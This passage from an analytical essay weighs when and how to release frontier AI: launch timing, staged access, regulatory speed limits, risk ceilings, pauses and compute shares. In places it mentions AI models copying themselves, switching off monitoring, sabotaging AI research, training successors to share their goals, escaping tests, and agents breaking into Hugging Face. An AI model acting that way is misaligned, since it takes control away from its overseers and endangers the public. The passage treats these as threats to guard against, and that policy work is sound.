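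Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied that patients choose whether to have surgery themselves, but a planner would make this choice for everyone. Bostrom answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and that the real decision will probably not come from an ideal process.

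The comparison with surgery is weakest where people's interests differ. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls at a rate of 30 percent a year. Under the basic rule, an 80-year-old with a 5 percent annual chance of dying should want to wait about 13 months, while a healthy person in their early twenties, with an annual chance of about 0.07 percent, should want to wait almost 15 years. The rule gives 3.2 years for the average person, which is too long for the 80-year-old and too short for the younger person.

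Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. On an opposing view, a person who has reached about 70 has already had a full life, which would favour the young and a later launch. He replies that old people disagree. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they are entitled to impose a risk of death on the young.

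Every wait in these tables depends on an assumed rate of safety progress. Bostrom has no data on that rate, so he tries values from zero to 99 percent a year. With a starting risk of 80 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the best wait is about two years if safety work removes 90 percent of the risk a year, 76 years if it removes 1 percent, and forever if it removes nothing. Very slow progress favours an early launch when the starting risk is low and a very long wait when it is high.

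The models also assume that someone can choose the launch date and keep to it. Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. A temporary pause could also become permanent if, each time the date arrives, the people in charge prefer to wait a little longer. This risk is greatest for a pause with no exit condition.

### When faster progress lowers the total risk

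The timing rule assumes that the launch becomes safer as time passes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result that faster progress can't raise total risk rests on a different assumption, which is that the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. If δ(A) is the hazard at technology level A, and progress moves at v levels a year, the world spends 1/v years at each level and the total hazard is the sum of

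δ(A) / v

over all levels. Doubling the speed halves this sum. For example, five levels that each carry a hazard of 0.01 a year add up to 0.10 if the world spends two years at each, and to 0.05 if it spends one.

An earlier version of the paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020, gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall again at high levels. In Bostrom's summary, the world is in a "time of perils", able to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth can therefore raise the danger for a while but still improve humanity's chances in the long run, because it shortens the dangerous period.

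Faster progress can instead increase the total hazard if haste makes each move to a new level riskier. Suppose that in the same example each move also carries a step risk of 0.01 at the slower speed and 0.03 at the faster one. The total hazard is then 0.15 at the slower speed (0.10 from state risk plus 0.05 from step risk) and 0.20 at the faster one (0.05 plus 0.15). Faster progress helps only if it reduces the state risk at each level by more than it raises the step risk.

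How long to wait thus depends on where safety comes from. Waiting reduces the danger if safety comes from research that people can do at the current level of technology, but a development pause prolongs the danger if safety comes from wealth or protective technologies that arrive only with further progress. The timing of a pause also matters, because stopping before a dangerous level adds little risk, while stopping at that level leaves the world exposed for longer.

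### How long to hold a single model

For the developer with the cyber-capable model, the cost of waiting is not the whole 2.5 percent yearly death rate, because one model would prevent only a small share of those deaths. The developer can instead use the value of a benefit-year from the earlier example with four options. If a year of the model's service is worth b percentage points of mortality risk, the developer should minimise p(T) + b × T, and the best time to release is when

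p = b / g.

In that example, b was 0.107 points for a model that would cut mortality by a tenth. If safety work lowers the risk at a rate of 30 percent a year, the developer should release the model once the risk of doing so is down to about 0.36 percent. The best wait depends heavily on where the risk starts:

- *0.2 percent.* The developer should release the model at once.
- *0.5 percent.* It should wait about 13 months.
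- *2 percent.* It should wait 5.7 years. If a successor is due in two years, it should skip this model and work on making the successor safe.

The rule is easier to apply month by month. A month's delay is as bad as adding 0.107 ÷ 12, or about 0.009, points of risk, so the developer should keep holding the model as long as it expects the next month of safety work to remove more than that. If the remaining risk is 0.5 percent, the work would have to remove at least 1.8 percent of it. A team with a list of serious weaknesses that it can fix in the next few weeks will probably meet that threshold, but a team that has found nothing new for two months and has no better test to run probably won't.

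## Widening access in stages while learning about the danger

The timing rules assume that a model is released to all users at once. A developer can instead give its model to a few customers, watch what happens and decide later whether to widen access. The small release earns little at first, but it lets the developer respond to signs of danger before most people are exposed. Economists call the value of keeping this choice open "option value."

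### A two-period example

In this invented example, full use of a model brings $10 billion of benefits in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case full use also causes $40 billion of harm per period. The expected net benefit of full use is therefore 10 − 0.2 × 40, or $2 billion per period. Customers who get access keep it permanently. A release to a tenth of customers brings a tenth of the benefits and harms. If the model is dangerous, that release has a 75 percent chance of revealing the danger in the first period.

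| Plan | First period | Second period | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release at once | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A tenth, then everyone whatever happens | 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| A tenth, then everyone unless the danger appears | 0.2 | 6.05 | 6.25 |

The expected gain of $6.05 billion combines three possible outcomes. There is an 80 percent chance that the model is harmless and earns $10 billion, a 15 percent chance that the developer sees the danger and loses only $3 billion on the customers who already have access, and a 5 percent chance that the developer misses the danger and loses $30 billion.

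Being able to act on the news is therefore worth $4.05 billion, about twenty times what the small release earns in the first period. If the chance of danger were 30 percent, any release would lose money on average in the first period, but the small release would still be worth $3.9 billion over both periods.

The answer changes if the developer can withdraw access. If a full release would then be certain to reveal the danger, it would be worth $10 billion ($2 billion now and $8 billion later), compared with $6.7 billion for starting with a tenth. A small first stage is attractive when a large one can't be undone and when the small one reveals most of what the large one would.

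### When society learns as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same speed however many people use the technology. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may cause a disaster at an unknown date. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. If the initial probability is μ₀ and a disaster, if there is to be one, arrives at rate λ, the probability after t quiet years is

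μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt)).

In one numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent initial probability of being dangerous (μ₀). If it is dangerous, disaster arrives at a rate of 0.05 a year (λ), which means an average wait of 20 years. The probability of danger falls to 8.4 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3 percent after 40. As it falls, sectors with greater potential damage can adopt the technology.

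The table shows the best path under their formula. They assume a 4 percent discount rate, 2 percent annual growth for the old technology, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50 percent chance that a sector cannot switch back.

| Years without a disaster | Sectors using a technology that grows 0.6 points faster than the old one | Sectors using one that grows 1.8 points faster |
|---|---|---|
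| 10 | 0 percent | Under 1 percent |
| 20 | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 | 29 percent | 14 percent |
| 40 | 78 percent | 30 percent |
| 50 | 100 percent | 58 percent |
| 60 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. A better technology also takes longer to reach every sector, because its potential damage grows faster and its benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them, so waiting loses little of their value. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

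The planner in this model is not averse to risk and is cautious only because adoption can be irreversible. If every sector could switch back to the old technology, each should adopt the new one as soon as it became more productive.

These decades-long timelines are a poor guide to the length of a real rollout. The slower path depends on a growth rate of 3.8 percent, just below the discount rate of 4 percent, and both paths assume that a disaster would take 20 years on average to become apparent. If it would become apparent within a year on average, the formula for the first column gives full adoption in just under seven years. For a developer whose product will be obsolete in two years, the model's support for starting slowly and then widening access faster is more useful than its timelines.

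Acemoglu and Lensman also compare ways to slow firms down. A separate tax for each sector would work if the regulator knew the damage in each one. A single tax delays adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first, which is a problem when the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. Their example is AI-made disinformation, which could damage democracy while earning money for social media platforms. A regulator can instead bar the sectors with the greatest potential harm until a set date and leave the others free. In the model, some version of this rule always does better than no regulation, and adding a tax improves it further.

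### When learning comes from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans (a different economist from the Gan of earlier sections) questions the assumption that people can discover AI's harms without using it. He argues that laboratory tests can find direct effects but not those that arise as people change their behaviour. For example, a test can show that a model writes good school essays, but not whether students will lose motivation or find better ways to learn.

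In his model, the chance of noticing a harm in the first period equals the share of people who use the technology. The table applies this to the benefits and harms of the two-period example.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best first release if it can be undone | Best first release if it cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Everyone | Everyone |
| 20 percent | Everyone | 67 percent |
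| 28 percent | Everyone | 43 percent |
| 35 percent | Everyone | Nobody |
| 45 percent | Nobody | Nobody |

Without learning, nobody should use the model once the chance of danger exceeds 25 percent. Learning from a reversible release raises that limit to 40 percent, because a bad result does harm for only one period, while a good one makes later benefits possible. If the release is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimist more careful but can lead a mild pessimist to give some people access.

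*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, says that unless the danger is very worrying, a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They accept that people might also learn from early use, or that it might add to the danger, and leave both possibilities to later research.

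Which side is right depends on the harm. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether the developer's cyber-capable model can break into defended networks, but they can learn only from its use how criminals get around its safeguards or how fast hospitals repair the weaknesses it finds. Gans mostly has in mind harms from which society can recover, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for speed doesn't apply to a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it.

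### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning about the danger both from using the technology and from the passage of time. The developer may know more than the regulator, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how much of the harm the developer will bear. They find that, of all the rules the regulator could set, the one with the best worst-case result for society is a cap on how far the developer may expand in each period. The regulator raises or holds the cap according to its own evidence.

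Suppose a regulator allows access for 1 percent of customers in the first month and, if there is no serious incident, 5 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third. The first month passes without a serious incident, but the developer's engineers then find a weakness that the regulator doesn't know about, and the developer stops at 2 percent. The regulator should welcome this. In the model, the developer is always more willing to take risks than society, so news that makes the developer hesitate would make society hesitate too. Stopping at 2 percent also means the other 3 percent may never be exposed.

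The regulator also has to want to follow its rule later on. If it had announced a fixed timetable, it would regret letting the cap rise to 20 percent after an incident. If it had promised the developer a payment for reaching 5 percent, it would want to cancel the payment in the second month, because the money could push a worried developer to expand. The moving cap contains no such promise. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never want to replace.

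In their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) explain why a firm cap is safer than a tax. They consider harms that come rarely and all at once, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology. Each stretch without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident, just enough to continue when society, with the same evidence, would stop. Under a tax on each unit of expansion, society's loss from this weak optimism has no upper limit.

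The guarantee holds only if the developer and regulator start from the same beliefs, the regulator can work out its own best path, and the developer is never more cautious than society. The proof also doesn't establish how high the cap should be. A month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause now seemed premature, since stronger models had taught us a great deal without causing significant harm.

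### Why taxes fail when people disagree about the risk

Developers and regulators rarely start from the same beliefs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, assumes that developers are more optimistic than the regulator and that the regulator can't observe by how much.

Suppose a release would earn the developer $10 billion. Society expects it to cause $12 billion of harm to others, but the developer expects only $3 billion. A tax equal to the actual harm, charged afterwards, wouldn't stop the release, because the developer would expect to pay only $3 billion. And if the harm were larger than everything the developer owns, the developer couldn't pay the full tax.

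An advance tax of $12 billion would stop the release. But the regulator may want a trial on some users first, and a tax is a poor way to set the trial's size. At any single rate per user, developers with different beliefs would run trials of different sizes. The right rate for each developer depends on its beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator cap the number of users in the trial, then approve or withdraw the AI model after seeing the results. In their analysis, every developer wants a trial at least as large as the cap, so the regulator doesn't need to know what each developer believes. Financial regulators have run similar trials since 2015, and in 2026 Anthropic chose on its own to restrict the release of Claude Mythos.

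The best trial size depends on the ratio of the information's later value to the expected net harm from each trial user. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users, doubling this ratio quadruples the best size.

For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend either permission or a ban, with no trial. They represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so information from a trial comes too late to matter. That assumption fits an AI model that anyone can copy once a few people have it, but the two-period example is the better guide for a developer that can release to 1 percent of its customers and stop there.

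### Who should get access first

Release covers a range of choices, from keeping a model inside the company to publishing it for download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this view to the researcher Irene Solaiman and credits Toby Shevlane with the idea of structured access, in which customers use the model through an interface that the developer can monitor and shut off. This keeps most of the release reversible.

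The best early users gain a lot from the model, are easy to cut off and teach the developer something. The developer of the cyber-capable model could use these stages:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff and outside assessors | Whether the model can break into networks, and whether it tries to unasked | How customers and criminals would use it |
| Selected hospitals and security firms | Failures in real work, and how fast defenders repair weaknesses | Most deliberate misuse |
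| A random sample of ordinary customers | Misuse, stolen accounts and common failures | Very rare harms and effects of mass use |
| All customers, through the developer's servers | Effects of mass use | Harms that take years |
| Download | Little that the developer can still act on | |

Selected customers are the safest group to start with, and giving them early access gives defenders a head start. But they are also the least likely to attack anyone, so a second stage without attacks is little evidence of what criminals would do. The third stage should be a random sample because volunteers may differ from the people who get access later.

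*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected cyber harm from the most advanced models under different kinds of access. As of June 2026, only internal use was clearly below the paper's proposed limit. Access for trusted customers could also meet the limit if independent audits showed that identity checks, monitoring and protection against stolen accounts worked well enough. The estimates rely on rough assumptions, so they are better evidence for the order of the stages than for any particular limit.

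### How large a stage must be

As with safety tests, a stage needs about 3/p tasks to have a 95 percent chance of revealing a harm that occurs at rate p. This table assumes that all customers together would give the model 10 million tasks a month.

| How often the harm occurs | Tasks needed | Time with 1 percent of customers | Time with 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 | 1 day | A few hours |
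| Once in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 months | 9 days |
| Once in 10 million | 30 million | 25 years | 2.5 years |

If everyone used the model, the harm in the last row would happen about once a month. A developer that cares about such a harm can't wait for it to appear during a small stage and has to look for its causes in the laboratory.

Someone also has to notice the harm. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that reviewers are sure to recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appears at least ten times. Seeing it ten times takes about five times as many tasks as seeing it once.

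The amount of evidence required before release should depend on how bad a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a rule under which, if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only once the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. If the developer starts with a 20 percent chance of danger, and a dangerous model would cause visible harm once in 1,000 tasks, it needs about 3,200 tasks without harm. If the mistake were 10,000 times as bad as a delay, it would need about 7,800. The required number of tasks therefore grows by a factor of only 2.4 when the mistake is a hundred times worse, but grows tenfold when visible harm is ten times rarer.

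A developer also should not assume that a system is safe because no one has proved it harmful. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulated a rule that released an update unless a statistical test detected harm. With 512 examples for each type of case, the rule released a harmful update 93 percent of the time when there was one type and 99.7 percent when there were 32. A better rule requires evidence that the harm is below a stated limit.

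The developer should set that limit before the stage begins, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends for updates to AI agents. Otherwise, pressure to expand may influence what counts as a pass. Staff who check the results every day also need a statistical test designed for repeated checks, because checking an ordinary test daily gives them many chances to stop on a lucky result. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also proposes automatic triggers that reverse a rollout, for example after a data leak or a sudden change in how agents use their tools.

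A stage should continue as long as the harm another month is expected to prevent is at least as large as the benefits lost by waiting. Suppose full use of a model is worth $4 billion a month, so keeping access at 10 percent forgoes $3.6 billion a month. Suppose also that, if the model is dangerous, its full release would do $500 billion of irreversible harm. Another month of limited access then pays for itself if it has at least a 0.72 percent chance of revealing a danger that would stop the release. The required chance is lower if limiting access also prevents harm during that month.

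### When a stage teaches nothing

Widening access gradually helps only if the harm grows gradually too, and some harms appear only when many people use a model. If most companies rely on the same model, an attacker who finds a single flaw can strike them all at once. That can't happen during a stage in which only 1 percent of companies have access. Mass unemployment is similar, because workers who lose their jobs during a small stage can find others at firms without access.

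Wider access won't reveal other harms any sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a side effect may become visible only after enough time has passed. Doubling the number of schools that use a model, for example, would affect more children without showing any sooner what five years of use does to a child's education.

Developers learn least from a stage of deployment about catastrophes that can happen only once. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe during the stage. If the stage passes without a catastrophe, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only from 10 to 9.9 percent. The developer can learn more from warning signs, such as the model trying to copy itself or switch off its monitoring, but only if a dangerous model would be likely to show them at this scale. If the developer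 knows of no such signs, it should not widen access just because the stage passed without a catastrophe, and should use the time for safety work or better tests.

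## Capping risk, capping delay or fixing compute shares

A regulator that wants to slow AI development has to choose what its rule will limit. It can limit the danger itself, the length of the delay or the way companies divide their computing power. The AI Futures Project proposes four rules for American companies:

- *Pause.* Companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which leaves none for training stronger models.
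- *Minimum shares.* Companies must use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish.
- *Lag.* When companies use AI to do AI research, they may only use models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This delays the point at which a new model could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its own goals.
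- *Risk ceiling.* No company may create more than a set hazard, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month. Independent assessors estimate the hazard.

The group would introduce the rules in this order, choosing either the minimum shares or the lag. The pause needs almost no preparation, and the risk ceiling needs the most. The group still thinks a well-run ceiling would be best, because a company could keep its speed if it reduced the danger another way, such as by using a more expensive model whose reasoning people can follow.

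The Institute for Progress proposes that once automated AI research passes a danger threshold, companies should get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to serving customers or making further automation safer.

### Which outcome to leave uncertain

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways of limiting pollution when the regulator doesn't know what cleaning up will cost. A tax fixes the price of each ton but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain. The limit is better if the harm from each extra ton rises steeply, and the tax is better if the cost of removing each further ton rises steeply.

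Gan applies this reasoning to AI, where the regulator doesn't know the safety productivity. In an invented example, a model has a hazard of 4 percent a month, and the regulator must choose between a 1 percent ceiling and a six-month pause.

| Rule | If research halves the hazard every 3 months | If research halves it every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1 percent a month | 6 months' delay, then 1 percent | 18 months' delay, then 1 percent |
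| Six-month pause | 6 months' delay, then 1 percent | 6 months' delay, then 2.5 percent |

If research turns out to be slow, the risk ceiling adds a year of delay, while the fixed pause ends with a hazard two and a half times the ceiling. The ceiling is better if nobody else is close to releasing such a model. If a rival will release one within the year, the extra delay avoids little risk, and the fixed pause is better.

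The minimum shares and the lag resemble the fixed pause because, in Gan's model, they fix the date at which each new capability arrives, while the risk depends on how productive safety research is. In practice the dates would be uncertain too, because nobody knows how fast companies can improve models with 5 percent of their computing power. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a deployment tax, which would fix the price of using a model but leave both the amount of use and the risk uncertain.

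### When a regulator can promise both

A regulator may want to promise both a maximum hazard and a maximum delay. In the invented example, it can promise to reach a hazard of 1 percent within 12 months only if research halves the hazard at least every six months. Gan derives the same kind of condition for a whole period of AI development in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

His two papers discussed here are single-author preprints about developing AI. He used the AI model Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and checked the results himself. He chose his model's main numbers to fit the AI Futures Project's judgments, including its 75 and 40 percent risks, so his results show what those judgments imply.

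In the model, a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed it uses 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and development takes 18 months. The regulator promises that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late, which stands for the country's lead over its closest rival. It also promises that three companies together will never create a hazard above 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent each. Gan tests whether it can keep both promises in four steps:

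1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, enough for a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Cutting the hazard 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the whole cut takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The laboratory has 30 months in total (18 plus 12). If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30), no rule can keep both promises.

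A laboratory could pass this test by using all its computing power for safety, but it would then never develop the final model. Gan therefore looks for a plan that leaves room for development. The laboratory first spends 12 months on safety research alone, while its computing power quadruples. It then does the 18 months of development it would have done at full speed. This development would have taken half of its computing power without the delay but now takes an eighth, so the other seven eighths can go to safety.

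This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed with the assumed productivity. The plan is cheaper if the regulator can rule out weak research:

| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out, relative to Gan's assumption | Can it promise both? | Value of services lost over five years |
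|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 13 percent |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 4.1 percent |

The 13 percent understates the sacrifice, because customers would get nothing for 30 months. The figure looks small because computing power in the model grows about a thousandfold in five years, so most of the services come near the end. If development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the loss rises to 43 percent.

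The productivity limits depend less on how dangerous AI is. They stay the same whether the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, provided the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. But they depend heavily on whether safety research on early models still works on later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, the plan needs research to be slightly more productive than Gan assumes.

### Why a ceiling can leave a high total risk

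The total risk allowed under a monthly ceiling for each company grows with every month and with every company that reaches the frontier. If three companies stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months, the total hazard would be about 1.48, which is a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan notes that a budget for total hazard would limit the overall probability directly.

He also simulated the AI Futures Project's four rules, each adjusted to delay development by up to a year. The table shows the probability of catastrophe, which is 75 percent at full speed in every column.

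| Rule | Gan's main assumptions | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research benefits from growing computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 62.7 percent | 68.6 percent | 58.4 percent |
| Minimum shares | 16.4 percent | 59.7 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Lag | 68.2 percent | 87.1 percent | 39.0 percent |
| Risk ceiling | 64.5 percent | 99.5 percent | 1.3 percent |

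Minimum shares do well in all three columns because they increase safety research from the start. The ceiling has both the best and the worst result in the table. In this simulation, the laboratory changes nothing until it reaches the ceiling, after about 13 months, and then slows just enough to stay there. If safety research is weak, the laboratory spends many months with a dangerous model, and the total hazard can be higher than if it had hurried.

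The ceiling does not force companies to wait like this. Under Gan's main assumptions, the plan that starts with a year of safety research stays under the same ceiling and also delays development by a year, but leaves a risk of only 2 percent. A regulator that adopts a ceiling should therefore also require early safety research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a similar weakness in assessments of near-term risk, which may give companies too little reason to do long-term research.

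### When a pause comes too late

A pause in development gives researchers time to make later models safer, but the current model remains in use. In Gan's model, a month's pause reduces total hazard if

m × A > w,

where m is the rate at which safety research lowers later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the current model's hazard per month.

At the start of development, a month's pause cuts the total hazard by about 0.117 (0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002). By month 17, his formulas give 0.66 for the hazard still ahead and 0.183 a month for the current model's hazard, so a month's pause adds about 0.126 (0.183 − 0.086 × 0.66). The break-even point, after which a pause adds to the total hazard, is month 15.9 if safety research continues at its usual share of computing power. If all computing power goes to customers during the pause, researchers learn half as fast and the break-even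 point is month 14.8. If capability research's share goes to safety, it is month 16.7.

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late. It argues that minimum shares add most of their extra time while models are still weak, but that time is more valuable once models are strong enough to help with safety research and governance. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also objects that pauses don't provide the most time when capabilities are most critical.

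Gan's results support delaying a pause only under certain conditions. Under his main assumptions, a 12-month pause should start immediately, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the early knowledge is also lost as models improve, the best start moves to month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for pausing immediately. The gain from waiting is therefore modest even when both conditions favour it, and waiting too long can make the pause harmful.

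Gan finds that when computing power grows over time, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory restarts with more computing power and spends less time at each dangerous level. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk instead. The model assumes that rushing doesn't make each advance more dangerous. If it does, the benefit of an early pause could disappear.

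If a pause in development comes too late, the developer can still withdraw the dangerous AI. Gan's model doesn't include this option, but the AI Futures Project recommends it for a company that catches its AI trying to train a successor to share the AI's goals. Withdrawing the AI removes w, the hazard that makes a late pause harmful, as long as the AI hasn't already escaped or spread.

### Who should give up computing power

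More computing power for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two sources in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Taking one percentage point of compute from capability research delays the end of development by about three days. It also lowers total hazard by 25 percent more than taking the point from customers, because safety researchers get more time before each new capability arrives.

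But customers also lose from that delay, because they wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free once development ends. Whether this loss outweighs the extra safety depends on how much of the free computing power they could use. Gan calculates that safety research should draw on the customers' share if customers could eventually use more than 63.5 percent of all computing power. Otherwise, capability research should give up some of its share as well.

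This answer changes with other assumptions. Capability research should give up some computing power in any case if it starts with more than 64 percent of the total. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that serving paying customers made up at most 27 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent includes free users and some safety work, so capability research may have had less than 64 percent. Capability research should also give up some computing power if the value of extra AI services to customers falls quickly as supply grows, which short-run estimates of demand by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues suggest. The available evidence therefore tends to support taking at least some computing power from capability research.

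Gan's main risk estimates nevertheless assume that customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during development, or about two months' worth. If safety research gets a constant 14.8 percent of computing power in return, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If customers make most of the same sacrifice early, the probability falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the initial danger is lower. Safety research then gets more than a third of computing power at first, and its share returns to 5 percent by halfway through the range of capabilities. Shifting research earlier helps because it protects every later model and because customers lose less from giving up computing power while models are weak.

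### What carries over to deployment

Suppose that a full release of the developer's cyber-capable model would create a hazard of 0.8 percent a month and that the ceiling is 0.1 percent. The developer has to halve the hazard three times before full release. If its safety team needs two months for each halving, the hold must last six months. If the developer can wait only four and a half months, the team must halve the hazard every six weeks to meet the ceiling in time. This arithmetic carries over from Gan's model, as does the model's main lesson that nobody should promise both a maximum hazard and a maximum delay without evidence of how quickly safety research reduces the hazard.

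The plan of learning first and repeating development later doesn't apply here, because the model already exists and growing computing power won't make its release safer. But the developer can limit how many people use the model. Gan's laboratory lacks this option because the hazard in his model depends on how capable the AI is, not on how many people use it. A developer worried mainly about misuse might meet the ceiling immediately by giving access to only an eighth of its customers. It can't count on this if criminals are more likely than other customers to get access, or if the model might escape on its own.

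Rules designed for development can increase the danger from deployment. Reserving at least 70 percent of compute for customers pushes a company to serve more people, though it could do so with older models. With the nine-month lag, the public would probably get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage because society gets more time to respond, but it is a disadvantage when the main danger is criminals using the model.

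If misuse is the main danger, the case for taking computing power from customers is stronger than in Gan's model, because serving fewer customers makes people safer even before safety researchers use the freed computing power.

### Who could measure the hazard

Enforcing a risk ceiling requires an estimate of the risk for the coming month. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several independent assessors the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the risk over a set future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

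Whether a company complies could depend on how the assessors' estimates are combined. Suppose three assessors estimate the hazard at 0.1, 0.4 and 3 percent a month. The mean is about 1.2 percent, which exceeds a 1 percent ceiling, but the median is well below it. Disagreement on this scale is likely, because published estimates of AI risk differ by more than a factor of ten. A government that chose the assessors could also use them to favour or punish a company.

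Companies' own safety policies provide little help in setting a cap on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it reviewed below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown dangers, which an estimate of total hazard would have to include.

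Inspectors can check other things more easily. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that outsiders might verify, including claims about how much computing power a company uses for training, whether it has carried out specified safety tests and what those tests found. These are useful evidence about the hazard, but someone still has to judge from them how likely a catastrophe is.

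Minimum shares are easier to enforce, but a company could still get around them by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model and counting this as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project wants companies to agree not to buy such data and not to train on their customers' data. Auditors would check that companies comply, and that the computing power they report as serving outside customers is actually used for that.

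Telling safety research from capability research is harder, since much research is both. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results of research done with the safety share. A company would then have little reason to use that share for capability research, because its competitors would also benefit. But companies may keep their newest methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it to 25 percent once the arrangement works.

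*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that giving a wide range of auditors and assessors deep access could improve safety decisions so much that it might be worth giving up several years of slowdown in exchange. That may be too much to give up, but better assessment makes a shorter or narrower restriction easier to defend.

Nobody can yet measure a monthly hazard well enough to tell 0.8 percent from 1.2 percent, so a legal penalty shouldn't depend on that difference. Assessors might still recognise a hazard of 10 percent when the ceiling is 1 percent, for example if a model repeatedly tries to escape during tests. A regulator could therefore use their estimates to decide how strict to be, but base the enforceable rule on conditions inspectors can check. For the cyber-capable model, the rule could limit access to a tenth of customers until two outside teams have failed to get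 around the safeguards and hospitals have repaired the weaknesses the model found.

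## How rivals change the right strictness

How strict a restriction should be depends on how many other developers it binds, how far behind the unbound ones are, and how careful they will be. Suppose the developer with the cyber-capable model holds it for six months, but after two months a competitor starts selling a model that is just as good at breaking into networks. For the last four months, the hold no longer keeps that ability off the market.

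### When a rival supplies the same model

In this invented example, use of the developer's model would create a hazard of 0.2 percent a month. A rival later releases an equivalent model and takes half the users, or all of them if the developer is still holding its model back. The rival's model is either as safe as the developer's or three times as dangerous. The table shows how much total hazard a six-month hold avoids, in percentage points.

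| Rival releases after | Equally safe rival | Rival three times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Six months or more | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Four months | 0.8 | 0.4 |
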